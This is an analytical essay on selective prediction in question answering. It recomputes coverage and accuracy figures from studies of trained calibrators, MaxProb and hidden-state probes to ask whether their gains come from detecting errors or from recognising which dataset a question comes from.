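The accuracies in the dataset table allow a stricter test than the trained classifier. Imagine a score that identifies SQuAD questions without error and contains no other information. The system answers the SQuAD questions in random order and then the unfamiliar ones in random order. Once it has answered all of SQuAD, coverage is 50% and accuracy is 80.95%. It can then add unfamiliar questions, on which accuracy averages 38.9%, until overall accuracy falls to 80%. If *x* is the number it adds, as a share of the whole test set, then

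(0.5 × 0.8095 + 0.389*x*) / (0.5 + *x*) = 0.80

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.012, so coverage at 80% accuracy is about 51%.

These calculations, like those below, are approximate because they start from averages over the pairings. The averaging introduces little error here, since dividing the overall accuracy on the mixture, 59.9%, by 0.8 and 0.9 gives almost exactly the best possible coverages that Kamath and colleagues report.

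| Confidence score | Risk-coverage area (× 100) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect domain recognition | about 25.5 | about 51% | 0% |
| Classifier trained to recognize SQuAD | 24.23 | 37.91% | 14.26% |
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.23% | 21.07% |
| Calibrator trained on the mix | 18.47 | 56.06% | 29.42% |

Perfect domain recognition would have beaten MaxProb on the paper's main measure and come within about five points of the calibrator. This is largely because the accuracy target happened to be 80%. The system's accuracy on SQuAD was just above that, so it could answer every SQuAD question without ranking them. With a target of 82%, perfect domain recognition would have had no coverage.

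The 90% column is therefore much more informative. No random selection of SQuAD answers is 90% right, except by luck in a very small sample, so a score that only recognizes the domain has no coverage at that accuracy. The calibrator covers 29.42% and MaxProb covers 21.07%, so both must rank right answers above wrong ones within at least one domain. MaxProb does this without training on marked answers.

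Even the classifier trained to recognize SQuAD did better than perfect domain recognition at 90%. Its inputs included the answering model's probabilities, which tend to be high both for SQuAD questions and for right answers. Although the classifier was trained only to identify the source, its score therefore contained some information about errors, which makes the control harder to interpret.

An abstention model could exceed this ceiling without detecting errors if it recognized which topics within SQuAD are easy or hard. The calibrator had little opportunity to do this because its inputs included no words from the question or passage. It could learn that longer passages are harder, but the topic could influence it only by changing the answering model's probabilities.

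### Removing one feature at a time

Kamath and colleagues retrained the calibrator without some of its inputs to see which ones mattered.

| Inputs | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 56.06% | 29.42% |
| Without the top probability | 55.46% | 29.27% |
| Without the second to fifth probabilities | 54.29% | 26.67% |
| Without any probabilities | 24.57% | 0.08% |
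| Without passage length | 51.73% | 24.24% |
| Without answer length | 55.67% | 29.30% |

Without the probabilities, the calibrator has only the two lengths, and it does far worse than MaxProb. It can answer almost no questions while maintaining 90% accuracy, as one would expect from a score that mostly reflects the domain. If only the top probability is removed, there is little effect because the next four contain most of the same information. When they are all small, the top one is usually large.

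This is evidence that the model detects errors, but it is weaker evidence than the 90% ceiling. MaxProb is lower on average for unfamiliar questions than for SQuAD questions, so the probabilities also help identify the domain. Taking them out removes information about both errors and the domain.

Removing passage length from the calibrator's inputs lowers coverage at 80% accuracy by 4.3 points, more than half of the calibrator's 7.8-point advantage over MaxProb. At 90% accuracy, it lowers coverage by 5.2 points, out of an advantage of 8.4. Kamath and colleagues say length could help because longer passages contain more candidate answers and because length differs greatly between datasets. The first reason would make length a sign of difficulty within any dataset, while the second would make it a sign of the domain.

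The figures from Fisch and colleagues favor the second reason. Accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets does not consistently fall as passages get longer, as it should if long passages were hard mainly because they contain more candidate answers. TriviaQA has the longest passages of the five and the highest accuracy, while SearchQA, with passages nearly as long, has the lowest. Natural Questions has passages about as short as SQuAD's, but the answering model gets only 43% of its questions right. Length does separate SQuAD well from NewsQA, TriviaQA and SearchQA. This comparison is only suggestive because the five datasets differ in many other ways, and length could still be a sign of difficulty within each of them.

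The calibrator gained most when the known dataset used to train it and the unknown dataset used to test it had similar passages. TriviaQA and SearchQA are both built from web search results, and training on either one helped most with the other. Training on NewsQA, the only other dataset from outside Wikipedia, helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA. One would also expect these results if the calibrator had learned to lower its scores for long passages from outside Wikipedia, though similar passages might also lead to similar mistakes.

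In *Selective Prediction under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Kamath (2020) reports that adding question length and the word overlap between question and passage as features lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.06% to 55.51%. Kamath suggests that these features can have opposite meanings in different datasets. A long SQuAD question may offer more words to match against the passage, whereas a long HotpotQA question may join two conditions that a SQuAD-trained model cannot combine.

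### Tests on a single domain

The SQuAD-only calibrator's performance seems to be strong evidence for error detection. Because it saw no other dataset in training, it could not have learned that the answering model does worse elsewhere. It still improved on MaxProb by 5.4 points, about 70% of the mixed calibrator's 7.8-point gain. Measured by risk-coverage area, its improvement was about 61% of the mixed calibrator's.

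Another of the paper's experiments undermines this reading. Kamath and colleagues varied the proportion of SQuAD questions in both the calibrator's training set and the test set from none to all. The calibrator's advantage over MaxProb in area under the risk-coverage curve was largest on mixtures and close to zero at both ends. At the all-SQuAD end, it was in effect the SQuAD-only calibrator, and it ranked SQuAD answers only about as well as MaxProb did.

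The calibrator's gain on the mixture must have come from better ordering of the unfamiliar answers, or of SQuAD answers against unfamiliar ones, rather than from finding more errors in SQuAD. The second explanation seems more likely, because a calibrator trained and tested only on unfamiliar data also had almost no advantage.

A calibrator trained only on SQuAD can learn that answers are less reliable when the passage is long or the probability distribution is spread out. Unfamiliar questions have these features more often, so they get lower scores. Learning to detect errors in SQuAD can therefore also separate the domains when the data changes. This separation is not evidence that the calibrator is better than MaxProb at picking out the correct answers to unfamiliar questions.

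Inside a single domain, the calibrator performs about as well as MaxProb, which detects errors reasonably well. The calibrator's near-zero advantage therefore doesn't mean that it fails there. Training the calibrator appears to add very little unless domains are mixed.

### How much of each domain the system answers

A breakdown in the appendix shows the correction. For each accuracy target, Kamath and colleagues list the shares of answered questions that came from SQuAD and from the unfamiliar data, along with the accuracy on each. The paper labels these shares "coverage", but they add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of answered questions rather than the fraction of each domain's questions that the system answered.

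Coverage in the usual sense, the share of a dataset's questions that were answered, has to be calculated. At 80% accuracy, MaxProb answered 48.23% of the test set, and 61.59% of those answers were to SQuAD questions. The SQuAD questions it answered therefore made up 29.7% of the test set. Since SQuAD made up half of the test set, MaxProb answered about 59% of the SQuAD questions. The other entries were calculated the same way.

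| Target | Score | SQuAD answered | Accuracy on those | Unfamiliar answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | MaxProb | about 59% | 92.5% | about 37% | 58.0% |
| 80% | Calibrator | about 76% | 89.1% | about 36% | 59.6% |
| 90% | MaxProb | about 29% | 97.4% | about 14% | 71.2% |
| 90% | Calibrator | about 46% | 94.4% | about 13% | 72.3% |

The accuracy columns are strong evidence that the scores detect errors within domains. Of the answers released from the unfamiliar datasets, 58% to 72% were right, compared with about 39% of all answers from those datasets. If a score depended only on the domain, the two rates would be about the same. Releasing more answers from the easier datasets can't explain the difference, because accuracy is below 49% on all five. The released SQuAD answers were also more accurate than SQuAD answers overall. But MaxProb does nearly as well as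 the calibrator on both SQuAD and the unfamiliar datasets.

At the 80% target, the calibrator raises coverage of SQuAD by about 16 points, while coverage of the unfamiliar data stays almost the same. Kamath and colleagues attribute the improvement to the calibrator being less overconfident on unfamiliar questions, which lets the system answer more SQuAD questions. This explanation is consistent with the recount, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the system refuses many more unfamiliar questions. The unfamiliar scores fall relative to the SQuAD scores, so the developer can lower the threshold and still let through about the same number of unfamiliar answers.

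About 77% of the extra SQuAD answers are right, which is below SQuAD's average. Adding them raises the number of wrong SQuAD answers shown to users from about 4 to 8 per 100 SQuAD questions. They were still worth adding because 77% is close to the system's target. With MaxProb, a threshold low enough to release them would also have released many more answers from the unfamiliar datasets, most of them probably wrong.

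These figures fit an explanation in which the answering model's probabilities separate right from wrong answers within each domain, and the calibrator mostly puts the domains on a common scale. Under that explanation, the calibrator resembles the score in the earlier two-domain example that uses both the domain and a sign of quality.

### The errors that remained

Kamath and colleagues also read some of the calibrator's mistakes. For two pairings, they drew 100 wrong answers from the 1,000 with the highest scores and 100 right answers from the 1,000 that the calibrator had scored far too low.

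With NewsQA as the known dataset and TriviaQA as the unknown one, 62% of the confident answers marked wrong were valid alternatives or slightly different stretches of text from the reference. With HotpotQA as the unknown dataset, the figure was 34%. The calibrator was right to be confident in these answers, but exact-match scoring penalized it for them. Because SQuAD lists several acceptable answers for its test questions, these scoring errors probably also lower measured accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets relative to SQuAD.

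The right answers with low scores are cases where the question is unfamiliar but the answering model succeeds, which a domain recognizer gets wrong. On TriviaQA, 45% of these answers required the model to connect references far apart in the passage, and another 25% came from passages without enough evidence to support the answer. On HotpotQA, 65% came from passages with only one phrase that could plausibly answer the question, so the model may have guessed without combining the two paragraphs.

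Kamath and colleagues consider low confidence justified in the HotpotQA cases. That is reasonable if the calibrator is meant to judge whether the model understood the question, but it was trained only on whether the answer matched the reference answer. By that label, a lucky guess counts as correct, and withholding it reduces coverage. Both samples come from the extremes of the calibrator's scores, so none of these percentages represents its errors in general.

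### Two tests the experiment lacks

If the calibrator helps mainly by correcting for differences between domains, a simpler correction should do nearly as well. One could test this by fitting MaxProb to the observed accuracy separately in each domain and comparing the result with the calibrator on the mixture. In the thesis, Kamath rules out this correction as a practical method because the system doesn't know which domain a question comes from, but the researchers did know and could have used the correction as a diagnostic.

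The recount allows a rough estimate of the result. Suppose MaxProb ranks SQuAD answers as well as the calibrator does, as the single-domain test suggests. With a lower threshold for SQuAD and its old threshold for the unfamiliar data, it could then answer the same 76% of SQuAD at about 89% accuracy. It would answer about 56% of the whole test set at about 79% accuracy. The same arithmetic gives 79.5% for the calibrator, which actually achieved 80%, so the estimated difference is about half a point. This estimate depends on an assumption and can't replace the experiment.

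Work on images suggests that correcting confidence separately for each domain is worthwhile. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) reports that ordinary temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number before the softmax, left confidence poorly matched to accuracy when the data came from many domains. A method that used the domain structure of the calibration data did much better on those domains, and it was also the best of the methods compared on domains it had not seen. The paper measured calibration error, not ranking, so it shows only that a single scaling number does not work well for every domain.

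The experiment also did not test an unfamiliar dataset that is easier than SQuAD. All five unfamiliar datasets were much harder for the answering model, so a rule that lowered the score of anything unlike SQuAD would have helped in every pairing. The same rule would hurt on an easier dataset, as in the two-domain example.

The collection that Fisch and colleagues assembled has 12 more datasets in the same format that could have been used for such a test, including ones based on children's stories, movie plots and single sentences from Wikipedia. The SQuAD-trained model might not have been more accurate on any of them than on SQuAD, but even a dataset on which its accuracy was similar would have been informative. With no difference in error rate, an abstention model would have gained nothing by recognizing the source.

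Kamath and colleagues also retrained the answering model with 2,000 SearchQA questions added to its training data. Accuracy rose from 17.98% to 59.80% on SearchQA and from 48.43% to 56.58% on TriviaQA, although the training data still contained no TriviaQA questions. Applying the old calibrator to the new model would have shown whether the calibrator's scores followed the change in accuracy, but they used their retrained models only with MaxProb and test-time dropout.

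The base rate of correct answers can also shift without retraining. Kamath reports that the SQuAD-trained model answered 59.99% of HotpotQA's training questions correctly but only 44.80% of its validation questions, because the validation set contains only questions marked as hard. The researchers removed the easier training questions to avoid this mismatch. Keeping them would have provided a small natural test of whether a predictor responds to question difficulty or dataset identity.

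### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Kamath and colleagues distinguished their task from outlier detection, which means finding unusual inputs, because the answering model gets many unfamiliar questions right. Guérin and colleagues later made a broader argument in work on image classifiers. Their simulated perfect detector of unfamiliar images missed many errors, and they also object that unfamiliar inputs and errors are defined differently. Unfamiliarity depends on the training data and on where the researcher draws the line, while errors depend on the particular model, so two models trained on the same data can need different monitors. The rise in TriviaQA accuracy after training on SearchQA illustrates the difference, since the model made fewer errors on TriviaQA even though that dataset was still absent from the training data.

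The choice of target also affects which method looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors over 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar dataset, and the monitors ranked differently when scored on finding unfamiliar images than when scored on finding errors. One monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several more recent studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at finding errors.

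Li and colleagues make the reverse argument, that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Uncertainty measures how unsure the model is among the labels it knows. A photograph of two known objects is familiar, but the model has good reason to be unsure which label to give. An airplane is unfamiliar to a classifier of cats and dogs, yet it may share enough features with one of them to get a confident label.

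Li and colleagues found the same mismatch in language. They tested BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They set a threshold on its uncertainty that accepted 95% of MultiNLI examples, and over 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, also passed. The threshold therefore failed to recognize the source, but it may not have failed to detect errors, since SNLI asks for the same kind of judgment and BART may get much of it right. Only BART's accuracy on SNLI could settle that, and their test was not about accuracy.

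Training a model to be unsure about everything unfamiliar can also do harm. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to give uncertain predictions on a set of outliers. It became better at flagging most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 points.

Unfamiliarity can still help predict errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) studied models that summarize and translate text. On familiar inputs, the model's probabilities predicted the quality of its output reasonably well. On inputs unlike the training data, combining those probabilities with a separate measure of unfamiliarity worked much better. The 2020 calibrator seems to have learned a crude version of this combination, with passage length as its measure of unfamiliarity.

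In classification, researchers still rarely test the detection of unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs together. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that most measures treat the two separately, although a deployed system faces both at once. Kamath and colleagues tested on both at once, which made their experiment realistic.

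## Calibrators tested inside a single dataset

The calibrator that Kamath and colleagues trained in 2020 had almost no advantage over MaxProb when every question came from the same kind of source. Recognizing the source doesn't help on a single dataset, so a predictor that beats MaxProb there must use differences between the questions or between the answers.

A calibrator has to improve how answers are ranked by confidence. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) reports that temperature scaling made confidence match accuracy very closely in open-domain question answering. But neither temperature scaling nor three other existing methods improved a measure of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

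Three studies from 2021 and 2022 tested trained calibrators on single datasets, using answering models that are small by current standards.

### An in-domain test that mixes datasets

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, gave their calibrator information about the question and the passage as well as the answering model's confidence. They also added paraphrases made by translating text into another language and back (back translation). On reading comprehension benchmarks, they report 5–10% gains in calibration accuracy, which is how often the calibrator correctly judges whether an answer is right.

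Those gains are weaker evidence of error detection than they seem, because each standard in-domain test pools two datasets and the calibrator could gain by telling them apart. Only the tests on SQuAD-Adversarial, SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions use one dataset at a time, and the SQuAD 2.0 results include no MaxProb score for comparison. The gains also shrank when the calibrator's training data came from other datasets.

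Zhang, Gong and Choi also plotted their examples' embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent the text. A straight line could almost separate one dataset from another, but right and wrong answers overlapped much more. A calibrator given such embeddings can therefore identify the source far more easily than the errors.

### Seventeen datasets and few gains

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, ran the broadest comparison. Their 17 datasets covered question answering, duplicate detection and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested each method on the answering model's own dataset, on unfamiliar datasets and on adversarial ones, and found none that beat MaxProb consistently and considerably in all three settings.

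Three of the methods were trained calibrators. The first was a random forest that predicted whether the answer was right, and for question answering it used the same seven features as in 2020. The second used similar features but predicted a graded target, high for confident right answers and low for confident wrong ones. The third was a BERT model that read the full input text instead of these features. All three learned from held-out examples of the answering model's own dataset. The table gives the risk-coverage area (× 100, lower is better) on that dataset.

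| Dataset | Task | MaxProb | Random forest | Graded target | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Question answering | 6.71 | 6.15 | 6.25 | 14.72 |
| SNLI | Inference | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.61 | 7.02 |
| MNLI | Inference | 5.47 | 5.16 | 5.28 | 13.51 |
| DNLI | Inference | 7.36 | 3.88 | 3.90 | 5.46 |
| QQP | Duplicates | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| MRPC | Duplicates | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.52 | 13.35 |

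Except on DNLI, the feature-based calibrators improved on MaxProb by at most about half a point, and they were slightly worse on both duplicate-detection datasets. The SQuAD-trained random forest lowered the average area on five unfamiliar question answering datasets from 46.73 to 45.93. Both feature-based calibrators did worse than MaxProb on adversarial inference data, by 0.6 to 1.6 points.

The full-text calibrator did badly almost everywhere. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of correctly and incorrectly answered instances usually don't differ much, which agrees with the plot by Zhang, Gong and Choi. The text alone did help somewhat on SQuAD, where the calibrator's area was 14.72. Random ordering would give about 19 if the answering model got about 81% of SQuAD right, as the 2020 model did.

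### Training on 500 answers from the target dataset

A calibrator might do better if it is trained on the dataset where it will be used. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested this with a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD. They trained each calibrator on 500 marked answers from one target dataset, tested it on the rest of that dataset, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

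One target was SQuAD-Adversarial, in which each passage ends with a distractor sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) asked a system which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. It correctly answered John Elway until they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

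Besides the seven features from 2020, Ye and Durrett tried counts of different kinds of words, such as proper nouns in the question. They also tried features from LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to the answer by masking random words and rerunning the answering model. They measured the area under a curve of average F1 against coverage, where F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference. A larger area is better, and ranking the questions at random scores about the same as the answering model's average F1.

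| Confidence score | SQuAD-Adversarial | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 68.0 | about 62.1 | about 66.3 |
| MaxProb | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Seven features of 2020 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Seven features and word counts | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| All of these and LIME features | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the seven-feature calibrator was about as good as MaxProb, even though it was trained on the dataset it was tested on. With only 100 training examples, it was worse than MaxProb on both. The LIME features brought gains of 2.0 and 2.5 points, which cannot come from recognizing the dataset.

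The gain on SQuAD-Adversarial is much larger, at 13 points, partly because MaxProb beats a random order by only three points there. The distractors lead the answering model into confident mistakes. The calibrator relied heavily on how much the proper nouns in the question had influenced the answer. Distractors usually contain the wrong names, so a model that gave weight to the names in the question had probably not been misled. This is good evidence of error detection, because the feature describes how the model reached a particular answer.

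The calibrator trained on SQuAD-Adversarial did not transfer to ordinary questions. It scored 72.9 on TriviaQA and 71.4 on HotpotQA, both below MaxProb. Between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, however, calibrators kept about half of their gain over MaxProb. The one trained on TriviaQA beat MaxProb by 1.3 points on HotpotQA, and the one trained on HotpotQA beat it by 1.2 points on TriviaQA.

### Smaller domains inside a dataset

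Subgroups within a single dataset also have their own base rates, and these can matter a lot. On DNLI, the random forest nearly halved MaxProb's risk-coverage area, and Varshney and colleagues traced the gain to one feature, the answering model's predicted label. The answering model was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence followed from the other, 91% when it predicted a contradiction and 76% when it predicted neither.

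A score that used only these rates would have an AUROC of 0.68 if the model predicted the three labels equally often. Such a score treats every "neither" answer alike, just as a domain recognizer treats every TriviaQA answer alike. The calibrator's improvement over MaxProb also shrank on other data, from 3.48 points on DNLI to 1.24 on unfamiliar datasets, and on adversarial datasets the calibrator was 1.06 points worse than MaxProb.

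Question answering datasets have similar subgroups. *Transformers to Learn Hierarchical Contexts in Multiparty Dialogue for Span-based Question Answering* (2020) reports that a RoBERTa model answering questions about conversations got 68.3% of "where" questions exactly right but only 32.0% of "why" questions. If each question's score is the model's accuracy on that question type, and the six types are weighted by how often they occur, the AUROC is about 0.64, without using the passage or the answer.

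Answer length can also indicate how likely an answer is to be wrong on SQuAD. *A Fully Attention-Based Information Retriever* (2018) reports that two early models had F1 scores above 75% on answers shorter than four words, but 60.4% and 67.3% on answers longer than ten. Predicted answer length was one of the 2020 calibrator's seven features, so a calibrator could learn this difference in base rates within SQuAD.

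SQuAD 2.0 has the most extreme subgroup, its unanswerable questions. Kamath and colleagues point out that a model trained on the original SQuAD gets all of them wrong. If half the questions are unanswerable and the model gets 81% of the answerable ones right, a score that only separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones has an AUROC of 0.92. A high AUROC on this dataset could therefore be very weak evidence that a calibrator detects errors on answerable questions.

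Relying on such subgroups counts as error detection by the definition used so far, but it has the same weakness as recognizing the dataset. A calibrator that has learned to assign low confidence to answers to "why" questions will withhold correct answers if a new answering model gets better at those questions.

### Passages with and without a distractor

SQuAD-Adversarial can also contain an unnoticed mix of altered and unaltered passages. Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 SQuAD questions and wrote up to five distractors for each. Hugging Face's *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD* lists 3,560 items in the release, with identifiers that distinguish altered items from originals. Ye and Durrett removed the unaltered items and had 2,560 left, so the full release contains about 1,000 originals.

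Their answering model got 85.5% of ordinary SQuAD questions right and 62.1% of the altered ones. At those rates, a predictor that only detected whether a passage had been altered would reach an AUROC of about 0.61 on the full release. A predictor could not gain this way in Ye and Durrett's single-dataset test, but Zhang, Gong and Choi do not mention removing the original questions, so part of their SQuAD-Adversarial gain could come from detecting altered passages.

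Removing the originals leaves some shortcuts in place. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that the distractor always comes last and that its fake answer comes from a fixed set. Jia and Liang assigned one fake answer to each of 26 answer types, such as "Central Park" for one kind of proper noun. A predictor that read the text could learn to flag these answers, or any answer from the last sentence, as wrong. It would find many errors without checking whether the passage supported the answer. Ye and Durrett's features did not include the answer's wording or position, so their calibrator could not use these cues directly.

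The random splits may also be a weakness, because versions of the same question could end up in both the training and test sets. A calibrator might then recognize a question it had already seen. The word counts would help it most with this, since the question's wording stays the same across versions. Adding them to the seven-feature calibrator gained only 0.6 points, so the effect is probably small.

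### The same calibrators on mixed questions

Ye and Durrett also repeated the 2020 design, mixing equal numbers of SQuAD and target questions. This is the most direct comparison available because they used the same kind of answering model and the same measure as in their single-dataset tests. The table shows each calibrator's gain over MaxProb, in points of area under the F1-coverage curve, on the target dataset alone and on the mix with SQuAD.

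| Calibrator trained on | Target | Seven features, target only | Seven features, with SQuAD | LIME features, target only | LIME features, with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adversarial | SQuAD-Adversarial | +5.9 | +3.8 | +13.0 | +9.5 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | −0.1 | +3.2 | +2.0 | +3.8 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +4.9 |
| SQuAD-Adversarial | TriviaQA | −3.4 | +0.8 | −3.8 | +3.0 |
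| SQuAD-Adversarial | HotpotQA | −0.6 | +1.4 | −4.3 | +4.4 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD-Adversarial | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 | +5.9 |
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +4.5 |
| HotpotQA | SQuAD-Adversarial | −0.3 | +1.1 | −2.1 | +6.7 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | +0.3 | +2.7 | +1.2 | +3.6 |

The gain was larger on the mixture in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In eight of the 12 transfers to a new dataset, the calibrator ranked answers on the target dataset worse than MaxProb did, but beat MaxProb when the test also included SQuAD. Someone who saw only the mixed results would conclude that the calibrators had learned to find errors in datasets where they made the ranking worse.

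The calibrators in the mixed tests also had more training data, with 1,000 SQuAD questions and 1,000 from the other dataset, while those in the single-dataset tests had 500 questions from one dataset. The extra data probably explains little of the difference in results on TriviaQA and HotpotQA when the calibrator trained on the target dataset, because increasing the single-dataset training set from 300 to 500 examples added half a point or less. The SQuAD questions may have helped more in the transfer tests, by keeping the calibrator from relying on quirks of one dataset.

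The only exceptions were the two calibrators trained and tested on SQuAD-Adversarial, and in their case the mixture left less room for improvement than the single dataset did. If each F1 score is treated as all-or-nothing, a perfect ordering would score about 94 on SQuAD-Adversarial alone and 98 on the mixture. The LIME calibrator closed about 56% of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ordering on the single dataset, and about 74% on the mixture.

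Ye and Durrett attribute part of the mixed result to domain recognition. They suggest that the seven-feature calibrator lagged behind the LIME one in mixtures with SQuAD-Adversarial because that dataset is hard to distinguish from SQuAD by lengths and probabilities.

The question answering results of Varshney and colleagues allow a second comparison with the 2020 study by Kamath and colleagues, because both used the same measure, the same seven features and the same type of answering model. Varshney and colleagues' random forest, trained on SQuAD, reduced the risk-coverage area by 0.56 points on SQuAD and by an average of 0.80 points on unfamiliar datasets tested without SQuAD. The corresponding calibrator of Kamath and colleagues reduced it by 1.27 points on mixtures of SQuAD and unfamiliar data.

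Those raw gains exaggerate the contrast, because MaxProb is already close to the best possible ordering on SQuAD. If the two answering models were equally accurate, the calibrator closed about 12% of the remaining gap to the best possible ordering on SQuAD and about 4% on the unfamiliar datasets. On the mixtures it also closed about 12%, rising to 19% when it trained on unfamiliar data too. Zhang, Gong and Choi report calibration accuracy, which is a different kind of measure, so their gains can't be compared with these percentages.

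### Larger models

Studies of larger language models use probes instead of these calibrators, but how much the probes improve on the model's own probabilities still depends heavily on the dataset. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used a score that is 0 for a random ranking of answers and 1 for a perfect one. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the best probes averaged 0.63 on three short-answer datasets for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.57 for the probability of the answer. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.66 and 0.64. On datasets that required longer outputs, the answer's probability ranked answers no better than chance, while the best probe reached 0.32 for both models.

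Results vary even among short factual questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares a correctness probe with the probability of the whole answer for Llama 3.2 3B. It scores each method by how far its area under the risk-coverage curve exceeds the best possible area, so lower is better. On TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.087, against 0.194 for answer probability. The probe was barely better on the biomedical dataset BioASQ (0.237 against 0.244) and slightly worse on MedicalQA (0.242 against 0.225).

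A shortage of labeled answers is unlikely to be the main obstacle when the training and test questions come from the same dataset. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B in this setting and found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 examples.

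## Predicting errors from the question alone

A probe can predict errors from a model's hidden state before the model starts its answer. By then the model has processed the whole question, so the hidden state reflects the question's topic and wording as well as anything specific to the model's knowledge. The probe may therefore be using only the topic. One way to check is to train a second predictor without access to the hidden state and compare the two.

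*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) makes this comparison for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The paper calls the task hallucination prediction and defines a hallucination as any wrong answer to a factual question. The prediction is made before the model answers, because a predictor that also reads the answer could succeed through reading comprehension. The text of the answer can also reveal the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the HaluEval benchmark from word overlap between answers alone, because the benchmark puts a correct answer and an invented one in the same prompt. The same measure performed at chance on two datasets where models had written their answers freely.

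### Question-side and model-side information

Seo and colleagues divide the information in a hidden state into two parts. Question-side information is the same for any model given the question, such as the question's domain or whether it is a yes-or-no question. Model-side information is specific to the answering model, such as whether it has the fact and how confident it is. By their definition, a predictor measures self-awareness only if it uses model-side information.

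LLaMA's hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, and nobody knows how to split it directly into these two parts. Seo and colleagues instead estimate the question-side part with sBERT, a separate model that turns a sentence into an embedding. They assume that sBERT's 22.7 million parameters are enough to capture a question's topic and format but too few to store much factual knowledge.

They grade LLaMA's answers to the questions and train a small neural network to predict the grades from the questions' sBERT embeddings. The network's score on new questions is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They also train a network of the same design on LLaMA's hidden states, and use the difference between the two scores to estimate how much the model-side information contributes.

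The sBERT predictor is trained on labels that record whether LLaMA answered each question correctly, so Seo and colleagues' statement that it involves no information about LLaMA is true only of its inputs. From the labels, the predictor can learn that LLaMA is bad at a particular kind of question, and it would have learned something different from another model's labels.

The question-only predictor had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on all six datasets tested. Its HotpotQA score is 0.701 in one of the paper's tables and 0.684 in another, so the HotpotQA results are best set aside.

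### Shortcuts in the questions

Seo and colleagues list several ways to predict, without using LLaMA's internal state, whether its answers are correct. The most direct is to use the question's domain. ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, covers 31 types of relation, such as the field a person works in, and each relation counts as a domain. LLaMA's accuracy on a relation tends toward 0 or 1. If it got 83% right in half of the relations and 17% right in the other half, a score based only on the relation would have an AUROC of 0.83, as high as the question-only predictor's on ParaRel.

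The type of question also helps predict errors, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions in eight subjects, LLaMA got 73% of yes-or-no questions right and 55% of questions that ask for a named entity. Models also tend to give wrong answers to questions that depend on the date, such as "How old is Barack Obama?"

Incomplete answer keys create another shortcut. One ParaRel question is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the answer key lists only physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If LLaMA answers "mathematics", its correct answer is marked wrong. Many people have worked in more than one field, so a predictor can learn to give every "field of work" question a low score.

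Some of these shortcuts are more spurious than others. A predictor that exploits gaps in the answer key has learned how answers are marked, and it would lose its advantage if someone completed the key. Other shortcuts reflect real differences in accuracy, since a model is more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question and likely to be out of date about someone's age.

### When training and test domains do not overlap

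If a predictor has learned the base rate of each domain, it should do badly on domains outside its training data. Seo and colleagues tested this on three datasets, using the question-only predictor, the hidden-state probe, and a confidence score, which is the average probability of the most likely candidates for the first token of the answer.

With an ordinary prompt, that score can be misleading because the first token is often "The" or part of a name from the question, and its probability is high whether or not the model knows the answer. They therefore also told LLaMA to answer in one word. When asked to explain *Breaking Dawn*, the model then favored a token that begins the word "Twilight", the name of the series, instead of repeating the title.

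| Dataset | Test domains | Question-only predictor | Hidden-state probe | Confidence, ordinary prompt | Confidence, one-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Same as in training | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.710 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel | New | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.595 | 0.731 |
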